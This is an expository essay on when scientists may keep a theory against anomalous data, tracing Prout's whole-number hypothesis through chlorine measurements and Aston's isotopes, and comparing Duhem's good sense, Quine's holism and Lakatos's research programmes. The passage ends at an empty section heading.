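# When theory should override anomalous data: the philosophical accounts compared

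## What has to be decided when a prediction fails: the case of Prout's hypothesis

Scientists test a theory by working out what they should observe if it is true and checking whether they observe it. If they don't, the theory may be false, but the instrument may also have misread, the sample may have been impure, or some assumption linking the theory to the reading may have failed. Philosophers of science have argued for more than a century about how to choose among these possibilities, and in particular about when it is reasonable to keep the theory and distrust the data. Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine asked how far logic can settle the matter. Imre Lakatos looked at what a theory's defenders go on to discover. Jon Dorling, Colin Howson and Peter Urbach used probability theory, and Allan Franklin and Deborah Mayo studied ways to check the measurement separately from the theory. The same problem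 arises today in AI research, where arguments about which goals a training process favours can conflict with what researchers find inside the trained model.

A dispute in nineteenth-century chemistry makes a good first case because chemists measured the same quantity for decades and physicists have since found the answer. In 1815 the London physician William Prout proposed that the atomic weight of every element is a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's. Most of the well-studied elements came close, but as measurements of chlorine improved, its value settled near 35½.

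### Prout's and Thomson's whole numbers

Nobody in 1815 could weigh an atom, so chemists could measure only the proportions in which elements combine. They then fixed one element's weight by convention, setting hydrogen at 1, or oxygen at 1, 8, 10 or (later) 16. As Norton (2020) explains in *The Determination of Atomic Weights*, the results also depended on the chemical formulas they assumed. One gram of hydrogen combines with eight grams of oxygen, which makes oxygen's weight 8 if water is HO but 16 if water is H₂O. This problem does not affect chlorine, which combines with hydrogen one atom to one. A chlorine figure on the scale O = 8 can be compared directly with one on the scale O = 16, and hydrogen is very nearly 1 on both.

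Prout published his idea anonymously in two papers. Brock, in *The Life and Work of William Prout*, finds them so confused that readers could not tell what Prout meant by volume, atom and molecule. Prout worked mostly from gas densities that other chemists had measured. If equal volumes of gas hold equal numbers of molecules, the ratio of two gases' densities is also the ratio of the weights of their molecules. Giunta (2003), in *Prout's hypothesis*, compares the measured densities with the ones Prout used. With air as 1, the measured densities were 0.073 for hydrogen and 2.483 for chlorine. By the measured values, chlorine weighs 34.0 times as much as hydrogen, nitrogen 13.3 times and oxygen 15.1 times. Prout adjusted the densities of hydrogen and chlorine to 0.0694 and 2.5, and the ratios became 36 for chlorine, 14 for nitrogen and 16 for oxygen.

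Some of these adjustments were good science. Hydrogen is so light that direct weighing gave poor results, so Prout calculated its density from that of ammonia, a heavier gas that contains it. The Belgian chemist Stas, in *Researches on the Mutual Relations of Atomic Weights* (1860), credited him with reaching the right figure forty years before anyone measured it accurately. The chlorine adjustment was weaker. Prout took the measured density of hydrogen chloride gas, 1.278, assumed it was too low by the same proportion as the measured densities of oxygen and nitrogen, raised it to 1.2845, and subtracted hydrogen's share. *Prime Matter*, an annotated edition of the two papers, objects in its notes that a vague similarity of method is no reason to alter other people's measurements. In his table, Prout gave chlorine as 45 on the scale O = 10, where hydrogen is 1.25, and printed the experimental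 value, 44.1, beside it. On a scale where hydrogen is 1, these values are 36 and 35.28.

Chlorine did not yet clearly contradict the rule. Giunta estimates in the notes to *Prout's hypothesis* that the uncertainty in its density was about half the density of hydrogen, so there was no basis for saying whether the ratio of the two was a whole number. Potassium's weight was also too uncertain to settle the matter, since according to *Prime Matter* it could be anywhere from 39 to 41 times hydrogen's if Prout's analyses were accurate to one per cent.

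Thomas Thomson, professor of chemistry at Glasgow and editor of the journal that had printed Prout's papers, spent five years on experiments to establish the rule. In *An Attempt to Establish the First Principles of Chemistry by Experiment* (1825), he gave chlorine as 4.5 on the scale O = 1. Hydrogen is 0.125 on that scale, so chlorine is again exactly 36 times hydrogen. Thomson was open about how he arrived at such tidy figures. Joseph Louis Gay-Lussac had reported a chlorine density of 2.470. Thomson corrected it for moisture, reached 2.507, and added that if the gas had been a few degrees warmer than 60°F the answer would be exactly 2.5. A sample of saltpetre gave him 4 cubic inches of nitrogen where the expected composition required 4.004, and he decided that he might really have had 4.004 without noticing. When he got 4.25 for zinc and the Swedish analyst Jöns Jacob Berzelius got 4.03,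 he attributed the difference to Berzelius's metal, on the ground that zinc is never quite free of iron. On the hydrogen scale those two values are 34 and 32.3, and the modern value is 32.7.

One of Thomson's checks on chlorine shows how the result of a weighing can depend on an assumed atomic weight. He reported that 13.75 grains of silver, dissolved and then precipitated with common salt, yield 18.25 grains of silver chloride. The extra 4.5 grains are chlorine, and Thomson took 4.5 as chlorine's atomic weight, which follows only if silver's is 13.75. Eight years later Edward Turner put silver at 108 on O = 8, which is 13.5 on Thomson's scale. With that value, the same weighing gives chlorine an atomic weight of 4.42, or 35.3 times that of hydrogen.

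### Better measurements, from Turner to Stas

Berzelius had kept his decimals and found about 35.4. In 1828 he wrote of Thomson's book that the greatest civility its author's contemporaries could show was "to forget that it was ever published" (as translated in *Prime Matter*). British chemists still mostly used Thomson's numbers, while chemists on the Continent used Berzelius's.

Turner, professor of chemistry in the University of London, set out to discover which were right. He started in 1829 with *On the Composition of Chloride of Barium*, because Thomson had used that compound to obtain so many of his other weights. Thomson conceded the error and lowered barium from 70 to 68. In *Experimental Researches on Atomic Weights* (1833), Turner took up chlorine. Four compounds gave him values between 35.28 and 35.45 on the scale O = 8, and after checking these against the other elements he settled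 on 35.42. Thomson's weights implied that 100 grains of lead chloride should yield 104.28 grains of silver chloride, but Turner obtained 103.24.

All four routes depended on the composition of silver chloride, as Turner himself pointed out, and here Prout, who was a friend of his, had a specific objection. Silver chloride gives off acid at a certain stage of drying. Perhaps the analysts were losing chlorine before they weighed it. Turner dried some in the dark at 300°F and detected no acid. He then melted forty-one grains in one trial and ninety in another, and could not satisfy himself that the loss reached a hundredth of a grain. He also went round silver altogether, by extracting the mercury from a weighed amount of mercuric chloride and counting the remainder as chlorine. Since this method always loses a little mercury, it can only make chlorine look too heavy, and it gave 35.67. (Turner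 took mercury as 201 here. With the 202 he adopted later in the same paper the ceiling rises to about 35.9, which is still short of 36.)

He judged the hypothesis "at present untenable" as strict truth. But he did not deny that some simple relation might hold among atomic weights, and he doubted that chemical analysis was yet good enough to settle the question.

According to Merz (1906), the hypothesis was forgotten around 1830, and the French chemist Jean-Baptiste Dumas revived it in 1840. Stas, who had been Dumas's collaborator, describes what followed. Their new value for carbon agreed entirely with Prout's hypothesis. Jean Charles de Marignac in Geneva then measured chlorine in 1842 and 1843, confirmed that its atomic weight was not a whole number, and suggested that Prout had merely chosen a unit twice as large as it should be. If the unit is half the weight of a hydrogen atom, 35.5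 fits as well as 36. In 1857 Dumas allowed quarters too. Each change made the hypothesis easier to satisfy. With quarters allowed, every number is within 0.125 of a permitted value, so only very exact measurements could still count against the hypothesis.

Stas wrote that he had begun with "an almost absolute confidence" in Prout's hypothesis. For years some of his results supported it and others contradicted it, depending on the substance and method. In 1860 he published twelve series of determinations covering seven elements, which he had prepared and purified by several different procedures. In one series, 100 parts of silver should have corresponded to 68.981 parts of potassium chloride if the weights of silver, potassium and chlorine were 108, 39 and 35.5. Stas's results ranged from 69.099 to 69.107. Across the twelve series, the gap between the measured and predicted values was typically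 six to eight times the largest difference among the measurements. Stas concluded that the hypothesis was "a pure illusion".

Scientific American's *Atomic Weights* mentions two flaws in his technique. He dropped dry salt into silver nitrate solution, which traps some salt in the precipitate, and in his earlier work he ignored the slight solubility of silver chloride. Such errors change the later decimals but could not move chlorine's atomic weight from 35.46 to 35 or 36.

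Marignac, whose own value for chlorine differed from Stas's by only 0.004, accepted Stas's numbers in *Researches on the Mutual Relations of Atomic Weights by J. S. Stas* (1860) and predicted that no later chemist would bring them closer to Prout's law. But he did not give up the law, and he listed what else might be wrong. A compound might always contain a minute excess of one of its elements, as sulphuric acid becomes stable only with about one per cent of extra water. A solid being weighed might have absorbed oxygen or nitrogen from the air. Or perhaps the atoms of each element are groups of some more basic particle, and the weight of the group is "not exactly the sum" of the weights of its members. He offered this last idea only to show that an explanation was possible.

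Marignac also had a positive reason for keeping Prout's hypothesis. Stas's nine values missed the nearest half unit by 0.056 on average, which he thought was too little to be an accident. Random numbers would miss by 0.125 on average. The nine values are not independent of one another, so the comparison is rough, but Marignac was right that something was making atomic weights cluster.

The chlorine figures look more scattered than they are until one puts them on a common scale.

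| Source | Chlorine as published | Scale | On O = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prout, 1815, adjusted | 45 | O = 10 | 36 |
| Experimental value printed by Prout | 44.1 | O = 10 | 35.28 |
| Thomson, 1825 | 4.5 | O = 1 | 36 |
| Berzelius, as quoted by Turner | 35.412 | O = 8 | 35.412 |
| Turner, 1833 | 35.42 | O = 8 | 35.42 |
| Marignac, from experiments of 1843 | 35.456 | O = 8 | 35.456 |
| Stas, 1860 | 35.46 | O = 8 | 35.46 |

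### Two kinds of chlorine

The explanation came from research on radioactivity. In the early twentieth century Ernest Rutherford and his colleagues found that some radioactive elements must include atoms that differ in weight but behave the same way chemically. Frederick Soddy named such atoms isotopes. Chemists then prepared pure, chemically indistinguishable samples of lead from radioactive and other sources, and found that their atomic weights differed by far more than experimental error.

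The Cambridge physicist Francis Aston extended this to ordinary elements with his positive-ray spectrograph. It sends a thin beam of positively charged atoms through an electric field and then a magnetic one, which together bring particles of equal mass and charge to the same place on a photographic plate. This separates atoms that a chemist's balance can only weigh together, as an average over trillions. In *Isotopes and Atomic Weights* (1920), Aston reported that chlorine produced strong lines at 35 and 37 on the scale O = 16, and further lines at 36 and 38 where each kind of atom had picked up a hydrogen atom, but no line at its chemical atomic weight of 35.46. Aston won the 1922 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work.

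Natural chlorine contains about 75.8 per cent chlorine-35 and 24.2 per cent chlorine-37. On the modern scale, which sets carbon-12 at exactly 12, the two atoms weigh 34.969 and 36.966, and the average is

0.758 × 34.969 + 0.242 × 36.966 = 26.507 + 8.946 ≈ 35.45.

So the measurements were right. Stas had found the average weight of a chlorine atom very accurately. But he, Turner and Thomson had all wrongly assumed, as John Dalton did when he founded the atomic theory, that a chemically pure element contains one kind of atom. More careful purification would not have exposed the error, because chlorine's two isotopes go through chemical reactions together and occur in nearly the same proportions wherever the chlorine comes from. Marignac's programme of measuring by more and more independent methods would have kept producing 35.46. In 1897 William Ramsay reported that Paul Schützenberger and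 William Crookes had suggested that an atomic weight might be a mean, but they had no way of sorting the atoms to check.

Prout was not exactly right either. Aston found that hydrogen weighs 1.008 when oxygen is set at 16, so sixteen hydrogen atoms outweigh one oxygen atom, and a chlorine-35 atom weighs about 34.7 times as much as a hydrogen atom. The weights of single isotopes fall close to whole numbers on a suitable scale because nuclei consist of protons and neutrons, which have nearly the same mass. But protons and neutrons release energy when they bind into a nucleus, and the nucleus has less mass than its parts had separately. The Linda Hall Library's account of Prout uses this binding energy to explain why the oxygen atom is so light. Marignac's passing conjecture that the weight of a group might differ from the sum of its members' weights was therefore correct in outline, but nothing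 known in 1860 could have supported it, and the effect does not explain why chlorine's atomic weight is near 35½.

### The logic of a failed prediction

Three terms make it possible to state the problem in general. The core theory, T, is the theory whose survival is in question when a prediction fails. Here it is Prout's rule that the weight of any atom is a whole multiple of hydrogen's. An auxiliary assumption, A, is a further claim that one needs in order to derive the prediction from T. Auxiliary assumptions often concern instruments or conditions, and the one that mattered here was that pure chlorine contains only one kind of atom. The anomaly, E, is an observed result that contradicts what T and A together predict: chlorine at 35.46. The argument then runs:

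1. If T and A are both true, E does not occur.
2. E occurs.
3. Therefore T and A are not both true.

This argument is valid, but it shows only that T and A are not both true, which is less than either side in the dispute wanted. Stas concluded that T is false, but the premises equally allow T to be true and A false, or both to be false. Taken strictly, both were false in this case, since Prout's rule is off by about one per cent even for single isotopes. If the rule is taken as an approximation, T is true and only A is false. Stas's skill had put the second premise beyond reasonable doubt, if E means simply that chemists who follow his procedures will get 35.46, but more skilful weighing could not make the conclusion any more specific.

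In practice A consists of several assumptions. To predict a weight on Stas's balance from Prout's rule, a chemist has to assume that the compounds hold their elements in exact proportion, that the solids have absorbed no gas, that the weights of particles add up, that the balance and its corrections are sound, and that the element has one kind of atom. The failed prediction rules out only the case where T and all five assumptions are true, which leaves sixty-three other combinations of true and false. A chemist can eliminate some of these by testing an assumption directly. Turner did this in his experiments on silver chloride, where he tested the assumption Prout had complained about and found that it held. But nobody had the means to test the assumption that was actually false.

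### Degrees of belief

If logic leaves sixty-three possibilities open, a chemist may still think some of them far more likely than others. Several of the philosophical accounts express this with probabilities, read as degrees of belief between 0 and 1. The prior probability of a claim H, written P(H), is the degree of belief in it before some piece of evidence D comes in, and the posterior probability, P(H | D), is the degree of belief after taking D into account. The vertical bar means "given". Bayes's theorem connects the two:

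P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D)

Here P(D | H) is the probability of getting the evidence if H is true, and P(D) is the probability of getting it at all, whether H is true or not:

P(D) = P(D | H) × P(H) + P(D | not-H) × P(not-H)

Suppose a shop buys 20 per cent of its lamps from factory X and the rest from factory Y. Of X's lamps, 30 per cent flicker, and of Y's, 5 per cent. A customer brings back a lamp that flickers. In every thousand lamps, 200 come from X, of which 60 flicker, and 800 come from Y, of which 40 flicker. X made 60 of the 100 flickering lamps, so the probability that it made the customer's lamp is 0.6. Bayes's theorem gives the same result: 0.3 × 0.2 / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8) = 0.06 / 0.10 = 0.6. Learning that the lamp flickers raises the probability that X made it from 0.2 to 0.6.

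It is often easier to work with odds. The odds on a claim, o(H), are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.2 means odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, or one to four. In this form the theorem is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(D | H) / P(D | not-H)

For the lamp this is 0.25 × (0.30 / 0.05) = 0.25 × 6 = 1.5, or three to two, which again gives a probability of 0.6. The factor of 6 measures how strongly the evidence favours H over its denial. If both factories' lamps flickered equally often, the factor would be 1 and the flicker would not change the probability that the lamp came from X. The result also depends on the share of lamps that X supplied. If that share had been only 2 per cent, the probability after the same flicker would have been about 0.11.

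Counting gives all the numbers for the lamp but none for Prout's rule. Someone has to say how probable the rule was before Stas weighed anything, how probable it was that pure chlorine had only one kind of atom, and how probable a weight of 35.46 would be if the rule were false. The last probability is hard to assign because the falsity of Prout's rule does not by itself imply any particular weight for chlorine. Howson and Urbach have proposed figures for this case, but other philosophers dispute where such figures can come from. Lakatos, who also wrote about Prout, tried to judge the case without such figures.

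It is fairer to judge each account by the evidence chemists had at the time than to use our knowledge of isotopes and favor whichever account would have sided with Prout. A stubborn chemist who ignored all contrary data would have sided with him too. The evidence differed a good deal between 1830 and 1860. In 1830, Thomson put chlorine's atomic weight at 36 and Berzelius put it at about 35.4. Thomson blamed impure metals for his disagreements with Berzelius, and Turner had just found a serious error in one of Thomson's key compounds. By 1860, two excellent analysts agreed on chlorine to one part in nine thousand, and the rule's defenders had already cut its unit to a half and then to a quarter. But atomic weights still clustered in a way that Stas did not explain by calling the rule a "pure illusion". The question for each account is what a chemist who followed it should have done in 1830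 and in 1860.

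## Duhem and Quine: logic does not say which assumption is at fault

Chemists could not tell from the chlorine figures alone whether Prout's rule or one of their own assumptions was wrong. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that physicists are in this position whenever a prediction fails. In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, a chapter of his book *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906), he first describes physiology, where testing looks simpler. A physiologist believes that the front roots of the spinal nerves control movement and the rear roots carry sensation. He cuts a front root and watches whether part of the body loses movement but keeps feeling. While he watches, he can put his theory out of his mind. A physicist cannot, because he relies on theory to read his instruments. When he reports the strength of an electric current, he has seen only a needle move across a dial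 and has used physics to infer the current. Duhem added that chemists and physiologists also rely on physical theory when they use a thermometer, though they can leave it to physicists to justify that theory.

A physicist never tests one hypothesis alone. He needs several to derive a prediction, and more to establish whether it came true. If the prediction fails, he learns only that at least one of these hypotheses is wrong. If he blames the one he set out to test, he is assuming that all the others are true, and his conclusion is only as secure as that assumption.

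Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor rather than a watchmaker. A watchmaker can take a stopped watch apart and examine each wheel until he finds the broken one, but a doctor cannot dissect his patient and has to work out the cause from symptoms that affect the whole body. Even Turner's separate check on silver chloride, which seems to examine one part by itself, relied on a balance and a thermometer.

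### Foucault's experiment on the speed of light

Duhem's main example was an experiment that many physicists thought had settled what light is. In Newton's theory, light consists of tiny, very fast projectiles, which matter attracts at short range. When a projectile reaches a water surface, the water pulls it straight in. It speeds up in that direction, while its speed along the surface stays the same. If the light arrives at an angle i from the perpendicular and continues at an angle r, then

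speed in air × sin i = speed in water × sin r.

Measurements of refraction show that sin i is about 1.33 times sin r, so light should travel about a third faster in water than in air. In the wave theory of Christiaan Huygens and Augustin Fresnel, light bends because the part of the wave that enters the water first slows down. This inverts the ratio of the speeds, so light in water should travel at about three quarters of its speed in air.

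François Arago proposed an experiment to decide which was right, and Léon Foucault carried it out in 1850 with a rotating mirror. Foucault compared the positions of two spots of light, which depended on the speed of light in air and in water, and found that light travels more slowly in water. Arago had said beforehand that this result would prove light to be a wave and the opposite result would prove it to be a body. An experiment that decides between two hypotheses in this way is called a "crucial experiment", a term that comes from Francis Bacon.

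Duhem denied that Foucault's experiment was crucial, for two separate reasons. The first is that Foucault had tested much more than the idea that light consists of projectiles. The equation above also depends on how matter acts on the projectiles. If water could change their speed along the surface as well, neither the equation nor the prediction would follow. Duhem did not build a projectile theory that agreed with Foucault's result, but he thought that physicists would "undoubtedly" have built one if they had cared to try.

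His other reason would hold even if every other assumption in Newton's optics were certain. In geometry, Euclid could prove a theorem by showing that its denial leads to an absurdity, because either the theorem or its denial must be true. But light could be something other than projectiles or waves in a medium, and Duhem pointed out that James Clerk Maxwell had already described it as an electrical disturbance. Later physics supports Duhem's point, since physicists now hold that light delivers its energy in separate packets, as a stream of particles would, and also that it travels more slowly in water than in air.

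In another optical case, Henri Poincaré did work out how to rescue the theory. Franz Neumann had held that the vibrations in polarised light are parallel to the plane of polarisation. Otto Wiener deduced that two crossing beams should then produce alternate dark and light bands, looked for them with a photographic plate, and found none. But Wiener had assumed that the brightness of light depends on the average energy of motion in the vibrating medium. Poincaré showed that if brightness depends instead on the energy stored in the medium's deformation, Neumann's hypothesis is consistent with the absence of bands. The assumption Poincaré changed was about what the plate records, so his rescue kept the theory by reinterpreting the data.

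### Duhem's good sense

Duhem still thought some choices were more reasonable than others. In his example, a falling weight's acceleration varies slightly, although under the theory it should be constant in free fall. A physicist could give up the law or say that the air slowed the weight. Duhem thought nearly everyone would blame the air, and would be right to. Giving up the law would wreck a large theory that accounts for a great many facts, whereas corrections for things like air resistance do no such damage and have worked many times before. But physicists can protect a principle this way for too long. For thousands of years, the principle that light travels in straight lines was so basic that surveyors used light to define a straight line. When Francesco Grimaldi observed light spreading around obstacles, physicists at first blamed some source of error, and optics made great progress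 once they stopped doing so.

No rule determines when corrections to a theory become excuses. If one physicist keeps patching the old theory and another replaces its foundations, neither can accuse the other of a mistake in logic. But Duhem wrote that "pure logic is not the only rule for our judgments", and that some opinions are unreasonable even though they break no law of logic. He called the ability to recognise them good sense. Its reasons are vague and do not convince everyone at the same time, so such disputes can last a long time. Jean-Baptiste Biot kept adding hypotheses to defend the projectile theory of light while Fresnel produced new experiments against it. Biot gave up only after Foucault's result, twenty-three years after Fresnel's death. Duhem wrote that Biot could have continued without breaking any law of logic, but that he would have lacked good sense.

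This describes how one dispute ended, but a physicist in the middle of another would want to know what good sense is. Ariew (1984), in *The Duhem Thesis*, explains it as a kind of intuition that lies outside logic but is still part of reason. Duhem thought that mathematicians use the same faculty to see that an axiom is true. More recently, David Stump has read good sense as a set of intellectual and moral virtues, so that a choice between theories is justified if a competent and fair-minded scientist makes it. Milena Ivanova (2010) doubts that good sense can be a virtue. Verhaegh, in *Quine's 'Needlessly Strong' Holism*, lists her paper and Stump's (2007) among several in a continuing debate.

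Duhem's most definite statement on this is that a good judge of theories must be impartial as well as skilled in mathematics and experiment. He thought that vanity delays a decision more than anything else, because it makes a physicist too easy on his own theory and too hard on other people's. Other scientists can partly check whether someone is being impartial. Thomson, for example, adjusted one measurement after another until it fitted Prout's rule, and a critic could ask whether he would have made the same corrections if they had led away from it. But impartial people can still disagree. Stas and Marignac were both sympathetic to Prout's rule at first and accepted the same atomic weights, but only Stas abandoned the rule.

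The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* uses two cases from astronomy to argue that good sense offers little help. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, which led them to discover Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit also failed to fit, they supposed another planet, Vulcan, but it did not exist, and Einstein's general relativity eventually explained the orbit. Good sense supported the same move both times. This is a fair objection to anyone who expects to identify the false assumption in advance by using good sense. But Duhem claimed only that the evidence eventually becomes so one-sided that reasonable people stop arguing. With Mercury they did, though only after a better theory arrived.

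### Quine: any statement can be kept

The American philosopher W. V. Quine extended the argument from physics to everything people believe. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), he compared the whole of human knowledge, from geography to mathematics and logic, to a fabric that touches experience only along its edges. When an experience conflicts with it, we have to change something, but we have a wide choice of what. "Any statement can be held true come what may", he wrote, if we make drastic enough changes elsewhere. Suppose someone believes, to use Quine's example, that there are brick houses on Elm Street, but walks down it and sees none. He can keep his belief by "pleading hallucination", or even by changing the laws of logic. Conversely, Quine held that we might have reason to revise any statement. Some people had already proposed giving up the law of excluded middle, by which either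 a statement or its denial must be true, to simplify quantum mechanics.

Duhem had claimed much less. Ariew points out that Duhem's argument rested on the observation that physicists need theory to connect their hypotheses with what they see. Duhem did not apply it to sciences that can make this connection without theory, and he would have narrowed it further if someone had shown him exceptions in physics.

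Quine never suggested that blaming a hallucination was usually a good idea. In the same essay he wrote that people tend to disturb their beliefs as little as possible, and that they also look for simplicity. He later called the first of these the maxim of minimum mutilation. Carlson notes that he appealed to it most often when discussing changes to logic, which would do the most damage. Quine (1992), in *Pursuit of Truth*, explains how to apply it. In his example, mineralogists find an unfamiliar pink crystal and name it litholite. One of them guesses its chemical composition and works out that it should give off hydrogen sulphide when heated above 180°C. Suppose they heat some and smell nothing. They would then proceed as follows:

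1. Collect the sentences that together implied the smell. These include the guess about composition, a good deal of accepted chemistry, and common-sense assumptions such as that the thermometer works.
2. Set aside any that the prediction did not need.
3. Drop the one that seems most suspect, or that matters least to the rest of their theory. If the others still imply the smell, put it back and try another, and if that fails too, drop both.
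4. Look for other beliefs that imply whatever they have just dropped, and deal with those in the same way.

Scientists try to keep the total damage from all four steps as small as possible. They spare mathematics because they use it everywhere, and Quine thought this policy is all we mean when we call mathematics necessary. But they will accept a great deal of damage for a large gain in simplicity. Ultimately they want a theory that predicts well in future, and Quine said there is no recipe for that.

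He also withdrew some of his more sweeping language. In 1951 he had written that experience tests the whole of science at once. Forty years later he called this a "needlessly strong" statement, since a prediction needs only a cluster of sentences large enough to imply something observable. Many readers see this as a retreat, but Verhaegh argues that Quine changed his emphasis and not his view. The later wording is more useful to scientists whose prediction has failed, because they can't search all of science for the error. The mineralogists could at least begin to list what they had assumed about litholite.

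### Three claims that need separate arguments

People who cite Duhem and Quine together often have one of these claims in mind and argue for another:

- The group claim: a failed prediction refutes T and A together, and logic alone does not show which of them is false.
- The rescue claim: whatever happens, it is always possible to keep T by changing A.
- The parity claim: every way of keeping T is as reasonable as giving it up.

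Duhem argued for the group claim, and it is correct. Elliott Sober objects that scientists do distinguish the hypothesis they are testing from the assumptions they are using. A woman who takes a pregnancy test learns whether she is probably pregnant, but neither result gives her a reason to change her mind about how reliable such tests are. She would need a different experiment for that. Verhaegh replies that Sober is right about what she should believe, but that the group claim is only about logic, which does not forbid her to blame the test. The group claim would fail if somebody could prove A beyond all doubt, because a failed prediction would then refute T. Nobody can quite do that in physics, but the better the independent evidence for A, the closer a failed prediction comes to refuting T.

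The rescue claim is harder to assess, because it has neither a general proof nor an agreed counterexample. Adolf Grünbaum, a philosopher of physics, attacked it in the early 1960s. To keep T as part of an explanation of the anomaly E, a scientist needs some new assumption A′ such that T and A′ together imply E. The fact that A may be false does not guarantee that a suitable A′ exists. Trivial rescues are always possible. Someone who has said that ordinary buttermilk is highly toxic, and then sees people drink it safely, can announce that by "ordinary buttermilk" he means arsenic. Or he can let A′ be the statement that E occurs, which implies E without any help from T. Grünbaum wanted a guarantee that a non-trivial A′ exists, and no one has supplied it. He also believed he had found a case in the testing of physical geometry where none exists, but Millman (1990), in *Falsification and Grünbaum's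 Duhemian theses*, argues that this example fails.

Ariew thinks that Grünbaum's argument may succeed against Quine but does not apply to Duhem, who never made the rescue claim. Joy (1979), in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses*, reached the same conclusion about Duhem. In the passage on good sense, Duhem says that two physicists may each be content with their work if both succeed in fitting the facts, so he evidently thought they might fail. He had not shown enough to justify his "undoubtedly" about the projectile theory, but that remark concerns only one theory.

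Quine conceded at once. He told Grünbaum in a 1962 letter that the claim as he had used it was "probably trivial", and that he did not mind saving a statement by changing its meaning. He later gave a better answer. After a failed prediction, one has to stop believing a set of premises that implies something false, and dropping A achieves that. Finding an A′ that explains what happened is a further step, which scientists may or may not manage later. This weaker version of the rescue claim is true as long as T alone does not imply the false prediction. It also fits the chlorine case better than Grünbaum's demand does, because there was an assumption that reconciled whole-number weights with 35.46, although no chemist in 1860 could have stated it.

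Laudan, in *Demystifying Underdetermination*, agrees that the weaker version is true but thinks it shows very little. A scientist who drops A without replacing it can no longer explain the anomaly, and also loses whatever else A helped to explain and the support those successes gave the theory. Laudan distinguishes four relations between a theory and a piece of evidence: the theory may be consistent with the evidence, imply it, explain it, or be supported by it. Dropping A only makes the theory consistent with the anomaly, and even a successful A′ of Grünbaum's kind might only allow the theory to imply it. The parity claim requires the further assumption that whatever is logically possible is also reasonable. On that assumption, Laudan says, the flat-earth hypothesis would be as sound as the round-earth one.

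Laudan has refuted the parity claim, but it is doubtful that Quine ever held it. Laudan himself suspects that Quine would have disowned it, and says only that Quine's 1951 argument commits him to it. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an important part of Quine's account is his explanation of why most of the possible revisions would be foolish. Laudan still has a rejoinder, because Quine's reasons for calling them foolish are pragmatic ones, such as that they would be disruptive or complicated. These may not be reasons to think that the belief we keep is true, since a belief can be convenient to keep and still be false. Quine could reply that his maxims are meant to serve future prediction, not just convenience. But he gave no argument that the least disruptive change usually leads to the best predictions, and in the case of Mercury it did not.

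### What a scientist can do with this

It follows from the group claim that scientists should write down what a prediction depended on. Anyone who says that an anomaly refutes T should be able to name the assumptions in A and say why each is safe, and anyone who keeps T should be able to say which assumption they now doubt. Quine warned that nobody can finish such a list. He called the task a Herculean labour, and scientists do not attempt it in advance. A chemist might easily have left out the assumption that pure chlorine has only one kind of atom. Some entries would also be vague. For example, everyone accepts that salt dissolves in water if other things are equal, but no one can say exactly what the other things are.

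Listing the assumptions does not show which one is at fault either. Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, observes that scientists have more than formal logic to work with, and that the problem remaining from Duhem is to show good grounds for blaming one assumption rather than another. Quine's maxims are the closest either he or Duhem comes to ranking the assumptions. A chemist in 1830 could have applied them without much trouble. Thomson and Berzelius disagreed about chlorine, so the measurements were the most suspect item on the list, and doubting them would have required little change to other beliefs.

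By 1860 the measurements were no longer suspect, and the two maxims, conservatism and simplicity, supported different choices. Few other beliefs in chemistry depended on Prout's rule, whereas the assumption of one kind of atom per element went back to the founding of atomic theory. A chemist who wanted to disturb as few beliefs as possible would have dropped the rule, as Stas did. But atomic weights still clustered near whole and half numbers, so a chemist who cared more about simplicity could have kept the rule, as Marignac did. In 1995, in a passage that Verhaegh quotes, Quine wrote that he knew of no scale for weighing conservatism against simplicity, or even for measuring either one.

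## Lakatos: judge a rescue by the new facts it predicts

Duhem relied on good sense to decide when a scientist should stop protecting a theory. Lakatos (1978), in *The methodology of scientific research programmes*, objected that this makes the decision largely a matter of taste and fashion. He accepted that scientists can always protect a theory by changing an auxiliary assumption, but he counted a change as good only if it led them to predict things they had no other reason to expect, and at least some of those predictions came true.

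Lakatos developed this idea from the work of Karl Popper, who wanted scientists to name in advance an observation that would make them give up their theory. He replied that the best scientists don't do this. When Newton published his theory of gravitation, astronomers knew that it did not properly explain the Moon's motion, and they kept it anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) gives an older case. If the Earth goes round the Sun, the nearest stars should shift slightly against the more distant ones over a year. Nobody detected such a shift until 1838, almost three hundred years after Copernicus published his system, and by then astronomers had long accepted that the Earth moves.

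### The parts of a research programme

Lakatos thought philosophers should judge a whole series of theories, because a single version shows little about how its defenders respond to anomalies. He called such a series a research programme. Its theories share a hard core, a few claims that the scientists have decided not to give up when a prediction fails. In Newton's programme these were the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. To predict anything about the night sky from these laws, astronomers also need a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions about things like the masses of the planets and how the atmosphere bends light. When a prediction fails, they change something in the belt and leave the core alone. Lakatos called this policy the negative heuristic.

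The positive heuristic is a rough plan for improving the belt, and scientists can follow it without waiting for anomalies. As Lakatos tells it, Newton began with a single point-like planet going round a fixed Sun. His own third law ruled this out, so he let the Sun and the planet both move round their common centre of gravity. He then added more planets, turned the points into balls, made the balls spin, and let the planets pull on one another. He didn't worry much about the data until that stage. He knew that his early versions were false and roughly how he would replace them, so he would have learned little from their failed predictions. Lakatos concluded that scientists whose programme is going well may reasonably list its anomalies and put the list aside.

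He still needed to define "going well". Suppose scientists change a theory to deal with an anomaly, and the new version keeps everything the old one got right.

- The change is theoretically progressive if the new version also makes a novel prediction, that is, if it predicts something that neither the earlier versions nor rival theories led anyone to expect.
- It is empirically progressive if, in addition, observation has confirmed at least some of what is new.
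- It is degenerating if it fails either condition.

Lakatos was more lenient with whole programmes. Every change has to be theoretically progressive, meaning that it predicts new facts, but those predictions need to come true only now and then.

Under these definitions, adding an unrelated but correct prediction about comets to a theory of chlorine would count as progress. Lakatos ruled this out by requiring a closer connection between the addition and the rest of the theory, which he admitted was a concession to Duhem's idea of simplicity. For the same reason, he used "ad hoc" more broadly than most people do. He applied it not only to changes that predicted nothing new, which is the usual meaning, but also to changes whose new predictions all failed, and to changes whose predictions succeeded but which had nothing to do with the programme's plan.

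### Chlorine as a clash between two theories

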